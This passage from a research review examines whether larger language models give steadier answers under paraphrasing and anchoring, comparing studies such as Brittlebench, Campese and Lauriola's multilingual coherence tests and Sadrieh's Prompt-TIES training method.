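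Other studies find a less clear pattern. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured how anchors shift the probabilities that six open models assign to possible answers, which avoids the noise of sampling. Most of the shifts were towards the anchor, but their size varied substantially between models. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and reported that high and low hints consistently biased the stronger models. "Consistently" here describes how regularly the answers moved in the direction of the hint, not how far they moved. A model with little random variation will show even a modest shift on question after question, but in a noisier model the variation will often hide a shift of the same size.

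Confidence may matter more than size or knowledge. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Owusu and Feldman in which anchors changed models' answers when the models were right but had low confidence, and not when they were wrong with high confidence. A model with low confidence spreads its probability over several answers, so a small shift caused by an anchor or a rewording can change which answer is most likely.

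## Whether size itself is the cause

Besides having more parameters, a 32B model has usually learned more facts than a 1B model, makes fewer mistakes and leaves a different share of questions unanswered. Any of these differences could make its answers steadier. Experiments with numerical answers cover too few models to separate these causes. Broader comparisons exist, but they mostly use answers that are words, labels or multiple-choice options, so their results apply to numerical answers only if rewording affects both kinds of answer in the same way.

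### Comparisons across many models

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) includes a study of how different types of paraphrase affect models on 120 tasks. The tasks include writing titles, completing texts and summarising, so most answers were not numbers. Rewording the prompts improved results by an average of 6.4% in title generation, 6.0% in text completion and 6.3% in summarisation. Such gains are hard to compare between models of different sizes, because a larger model usually has fewer mistakes for a better wording to fix. If rewording raised a small model's accuracy from 60% to 66% and a large model's from 80% to 83%, the large model would look half as sensitive, even though rewording had fixed 15% of the failures in both.

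Campese and Lauriola, in *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, tested 11 models with 3.8B to 235B parameters. They took 1,000 factual questions, most with names or other short facts as answers, and had a language model write three versions of each in six languages. Their coherence score is the average similarity between the embeddings of a model's answers to equivalent questions. The score is poorly suited to numerical answers, because "290 kilometres" and "740 kilometres" would probably count as very similar.

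| Model | Accuracy, all languages | Coherence, all languages | Accuracy, English | Coherence, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4 3.8B | 26.0 | 41.7 | 25.1 | 48.0 |
| Phi4 14B | 27.3 | 47.3 | 27.8 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 31.6 | 43.1 | 28.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 29.4 | 44.0 | 27.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3 80B | 35.1 | 49.1 | 39.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 41.3 | 46.1 | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| Apertus 8B | 21.5 | 45.4 | 20.2 | 52.9 |
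| Apertus 70B | 31.5 | 51.6 | 30.7 | 57.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 29.2 | 41.3 | 27.3 | 44.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.9 | 49.9 | 31.2 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 28.9 | 38.6 | 24.0 | 44.0 |

Across all languages, coherence has a correlation of 0.42 with size and 0.39 with accuracy. With 11 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.60 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Using the logarithm of size, so that every doubling counts equally, raises the correlation with size to 0.54, which is still not significant. In English, coherence has a correlation of 0.49 with size and 0.64 with accuracy.

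Comparing models within families is more informative than the correlations. In Phi4, Apertus and GPT-OSS, the larger model is clearly more coherent, while Qwen3's coherence peaks at 80B. Between families, size predicts coherence poorly. Apertus 8B is the least accurate model in the table, yet it is more coherent than GPT-OSS 20B and DeepSeek R1 32B. Coherence also varies by language. Qwen3 4B scored 46.7 in Italian and 56.5 in Vietnamese, a wider gap than that between Qwen3 4B and 80B over all languages. However, the embeddings may not measure similarity equally well in every language.

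In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) conclude that training for desired behaviour (alignment) and reasoning design matter more than size alone. They asked five models 200 opinion questions, each with five rewordings, at temperature zero, and allowed only the answers "Yes", "No" or "Neither". Agreement between answers to the original questions and their rewordings, corrected for chance, was 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.64 for both Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Reasoner, but only 0.31 for Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

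These scores can't support a conclusion about size, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have not published the parameter counts of their three models. The two lowest scores may also be partly due to lopsided answers, since a model that says yes to nearly everything gets little credit for being consistent. Llama and GPT-3.5 gave the same answer as each other 92.9% of the time, which is what would happen if both did this. Some rewordings also change the meaning enough that a person could reasonably say yes to one version and no to the other. For example, a question about whether higher education should be free for students is reworded to be about whether students have a right to attend without paying.

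*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* compares 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, which the models answered with the number of an option rather than a quantity. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be less consistent across rewordings (a correlation of −0.51), but among larger models they tended to be more consistent (+0.79).

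Size may not be what reverses the relationship. Four of the small models, from BLOOM 560M to Falcon 7B, have the same accuracy as one another on each of the six tests, between 22 and 27%, and two more differ from them by a single point on one test. These models probably chose the same option almost every time, which would make their answers consistent but mostly wrong. This alone pulls down the correlation for small models. The models above 15B all average at least 72% accuracy. These results fit the idea that consistency depends on accuracy and is greater at low and high accuracy than in between.

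Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, argue most directly against the idea that making a model larger removes its sensitivity to prompts. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests and had models answer with a letter. The table shows the largest loss of accuracy from each kind of change, in percentage points, averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Rewording | Typos and spacing | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Average |
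|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1.18 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 4.60 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.49 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 3.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 11.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.01 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | 5.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5 | 5.66 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.13 |

Most of the loss in accuracy comes from typos and stray characters, which aren't rewordings. Rewording lowered the open models' accuracy by about one point at most, and the loss shrank with size in Qwen3. GPT-5 is the exception, but it ran with minimal reasoning. A loss near zero also doesn't mean that the answers stayed the same, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out in the average.

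Romanou and colleagues therefore also split the variance in correctness into parts due to the question and to the version of the prompt. The prompt accounts for about half in most of the open models, large and small, and for over a quarter in the commercial ones. As with the shares of variance for open estimates, models with equal shares can differ greatly in how often a new version changes the mark. A model with 60% accuracy has a total variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and one with 90% accuracy has 0.09. If the prompt accounts for half in both, two randomly drawn versions of a question receive different marks 24% of the time in the first model and 9% in the second. The researchers ran each version only once, so the prompt's share may include random variation, and they treat it as an upper limit.

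The older Llama-2-chat family provides clearer evidence against a size trend. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, cites *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), which found that the standard deviation of performance across prompts rose from 0.133 at 7B to 0.156 at 70B, even though average performance improved. The 70B model scored 9.4% with its worst prompt and 54.9% with its best. These scores measure performance, not changes in numerical answers, but they show that a larger model in the same family can be less steady.

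### Separating size from what comes with it

Comparing models within one family removes many of the other differences, but not all. Sadrieh's two Llama models, for instance, come from different releases (3.2 for 1B and 3.1 for 8B). GPT-OSS and the largest Qwen3 models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so their total size isn't directly comparable with that of models that use all of them.

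Accuracy is the hardest difference to control, because larger models in a family are usually more accurate. One solution is to compare two models only on questions they answer with equal accuracy. Accuracy and steadiness must then be measured on different wordings of each question. Otherwise the comparison is circular, because two models that each get four of eight wordings right have the same amount of disagreement by definition. Another solution is to keep size fixed and vary accuracy, by testing copies of one model saved at different stages of training. If the later copies are steadier, then steadiness can improve without an increase in size.

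Campese and Lauriola's results include pairs of models that differ in size but have similar accuracy. Across all languages, GPT-OSS 120B is hardly more accurate than GPT-OSS 20B (29.9% against 29.2%), but its coherence is 8.6 points higher. The larger Phi4 model gains 5.6 points of coherence and only 1.3 points of accuracy over the smaller one. This suggests that larger models gain some steadiness that accuracy doesn't capture. But the evidence is weak, because two models with equal accuracy may know different facts, and a more uniform style of answering would also raise the similarity score used to measure coherence.

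Three further differences are easier to remove:

- **Numerical precision.** Running every model at the same precision, which Lehmann and colleagues did not do, would prevent rounding from affecting only one end of the size range.
- **Decoding.** Every model needs the same setting, and ideally both greedy decoding and temperature 1, since the two may rank models differently.
- **Refusals and other missing answers.** Instead of entering zeros or running the prompt again, researchers could report missing answers separately and calculate the spread only on questions that all the models answered in every wording. This treats the models alike, although it favours easy questions.

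The Qwen3 series, tested on word problems, meets several of these conditions, but its larger models were also more accurate. No experiment with numerical answers has yet held accuracy fixed while varying size.

### Better-learned facts and near-ties

The most plausible link between size and steadiness is knowledge. If a model has learned a fact well, the right answer should be far more probable than any other, so a rewording that shifts the probabilities a little won't change which answer comes first. Several answers may be nearly tied when the model has learned the fact poorly, and the same small shift could then change its answer.

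The gap between the top two answers, in log-odds, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose a rewording shifts this gap by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.2.

| Ratio of the top two probabilities | Gap in log-odds | Chance that a rewording reverses them |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 to 1 | 0.5 | 34% |
| 20 to 1 | 3.0 | 0.6% |

A larger model could be steadier because its gaps are wider or because wording shifts them less. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, a question's template shifted the odds of recall at least as much in the 4B and 8B models as in the 3B model, which is weak evidence for the wider gaps.

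Other evidence fits the account without testing it fully. Small disturbances changed a model's text only where the leading tokens were close, and disagreement on word problems falls as accuracy rises. Sadrieh studied 11 language tasks with short answers or labels, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On average, 54% of the variation for individual questions came from wordings affecting different questions differently, rather than from some wordings being better overall. Near-ties would produce this pattern, because the same rewording would tip the model towards the right answer on one question and away from it on another.

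But near-ties can't explain everything. At temperature 1, a model's mean answer barely moves when two nearly tied answers swap rank, yet on most of Kunievsky and Evans's early questions, rewording moved Llama 70B's mean estimates less than Llama 3B's. Either rewording shifted the larger model's probabilities less, or its candidate answers were closer together in value. The Gemma models showed no such trend.

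A direct test would record the probabilities of a model's top two answers under one wording and use the gap between them to predict which answers change under other wordings. If answers with the same gap change equally often in small and large models, knowledge explains why larger models are steadier. If the larger model's answers still change less often, something else contributes.

### What researchers have seen inside models

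Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for the cause of prompt sensitivity in attention heads, the components of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. They translated each head's output into the words it most resembles. When the prompt was "The capital city of Japan is", some heads, which they call lexical task heads, produced words that describe the task, such as "cities" and "towns". Others, which they call retrieval heads, produced the answer, "Tokyo".

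They compared prompts that give an instruction with prompts that show examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". On average, 73% of the lexical task heads for a task were the same for both kinds of prompt, though the model didn't always activate them equally strongly. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and more strongly, than prompts that led to wrong ones.

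To test whether weak activation causes errors, Yang and colleagues reran failed prompts, replacing the output of the model's lexical task heads with the average output from successful prompts. Scaling up this average fixed some of the failures. More retrieval heads then found the correct answer and gave it a higher score.

These results are compatible with the near-tie account, because a higher score for the correct answer widens its lead over the alternatives. They also suggest that near-ties can arise in another way, when a model has learned a fact well but the prompt gives too weak a signal about which fact is wanted. In one example, the task was to name a product's maker, but one of the sample pairs matched the Hwasong-6 missile with North Korea, which could be its maker or its country. When the next product was the Bluesmobile, a car, the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge".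 Similarly, a vague question about a river might lead a model to give its length and its width nearly equal scores.

The evidence about rewording and size is indirect. The 17 main tasks have short answers, mostly words rather than numbers, and switching from instructions to examples changes a prompt much more than paraphrasing does. The heads accounted for 10 to 90% of performance, depending on the task. Yang and colleagues studied 13 models, but their main results come from one, Llama 3.1 8B, and don't show whether larger models activate these heads more reliably.

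### Training a model to ignore the wording

If training alone can make a small model steadier, steadiness doesn't depend only on size. Sadrieh tested this with Llama 1B and 8B and Qwen3 0.6B and 8B. He trained them on 48 datasets, with several human-written prompt templates for each, and tested them on 11 tasks they hadn't seen in training. The templates vary in structure as well as wording, and the answers were again mostly labels or short texts, not quantities.

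During training, each example produces a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every parameter. Sadrieh found that different templates often produce opposite adjustments to the same parameter. In Llama 1B, this happened between at least two templates for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the templates' gradients weakened them by about a fifth.

His method Prompt-TIES resolves these conflicts parameter by parameter. It discards the smallest 20% of the values in each template's gradient, adds up the rest to find the dominant direction, and averages only the values in that direction. If three templates produce adjustments of +3, +2 and −1, ordinary averaging gives +1.33, while Prompt-TIES drops the −1 and gives +2.5. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards values at random instead of by size.

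Both methods roughly halved the variance between templates in the two small models. The measure covers only questions that a model answered correctly with at least one template, so consistent failure doesn't count as steadiness. Accuracy fell somewhat in Llama 1B, while in Qwen3 0.6B the two methods did best on both accuracy and steadiness. The methods mainly stopped individual questions from switching between right and wrong, but the gap between the best and worst templates hardly changed.

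Sadrieh also examined six questions on which Llama 1B's answers had varied most after ordinary training with several templates. With Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template on four of the six, including one it always got wrong. Questions chosen because one model was unusually unsteady on them will tend to look steadier in any other model, so the results from the full tests are better evidence than these six questions.

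Rewarding consistency more directly worked less well. The PPCL method penalises a model when different templates lead to different probabilities. In the Llama models, it made the probabilities more alike on the kinds of task used in training, but the advantage disappeared on new tasks. Using more templates in ordinary training helped the small models, though each added template helped less than the one before.

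Even after the best training, the small models had a variance of about 0.06, compared with less than 0.03 for the best large (8B) models. If every answer were either right or wrong, two templates would give different results about 12% of the time for the small models and less than 6% for the large ones.

That remaining gap can't be attributed to size alone, because the models also differ in training method and accuracy. Sadrieh adjusted all the parameters of the small models but trained the 8B models with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE lost their advantage on the 8B models, possibly because LoRA's updates are harder to combine. Restricting the comparison to solvable questions doesn't fully correct for the difference in accuracy. On a task with two possible answers and ten templates, a model that guesses will be right at least once on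 99.9% of questions. Nearly all of those questions then count as solvable but unstable, which makes a less accurate model look more sensitive to wording than it is.
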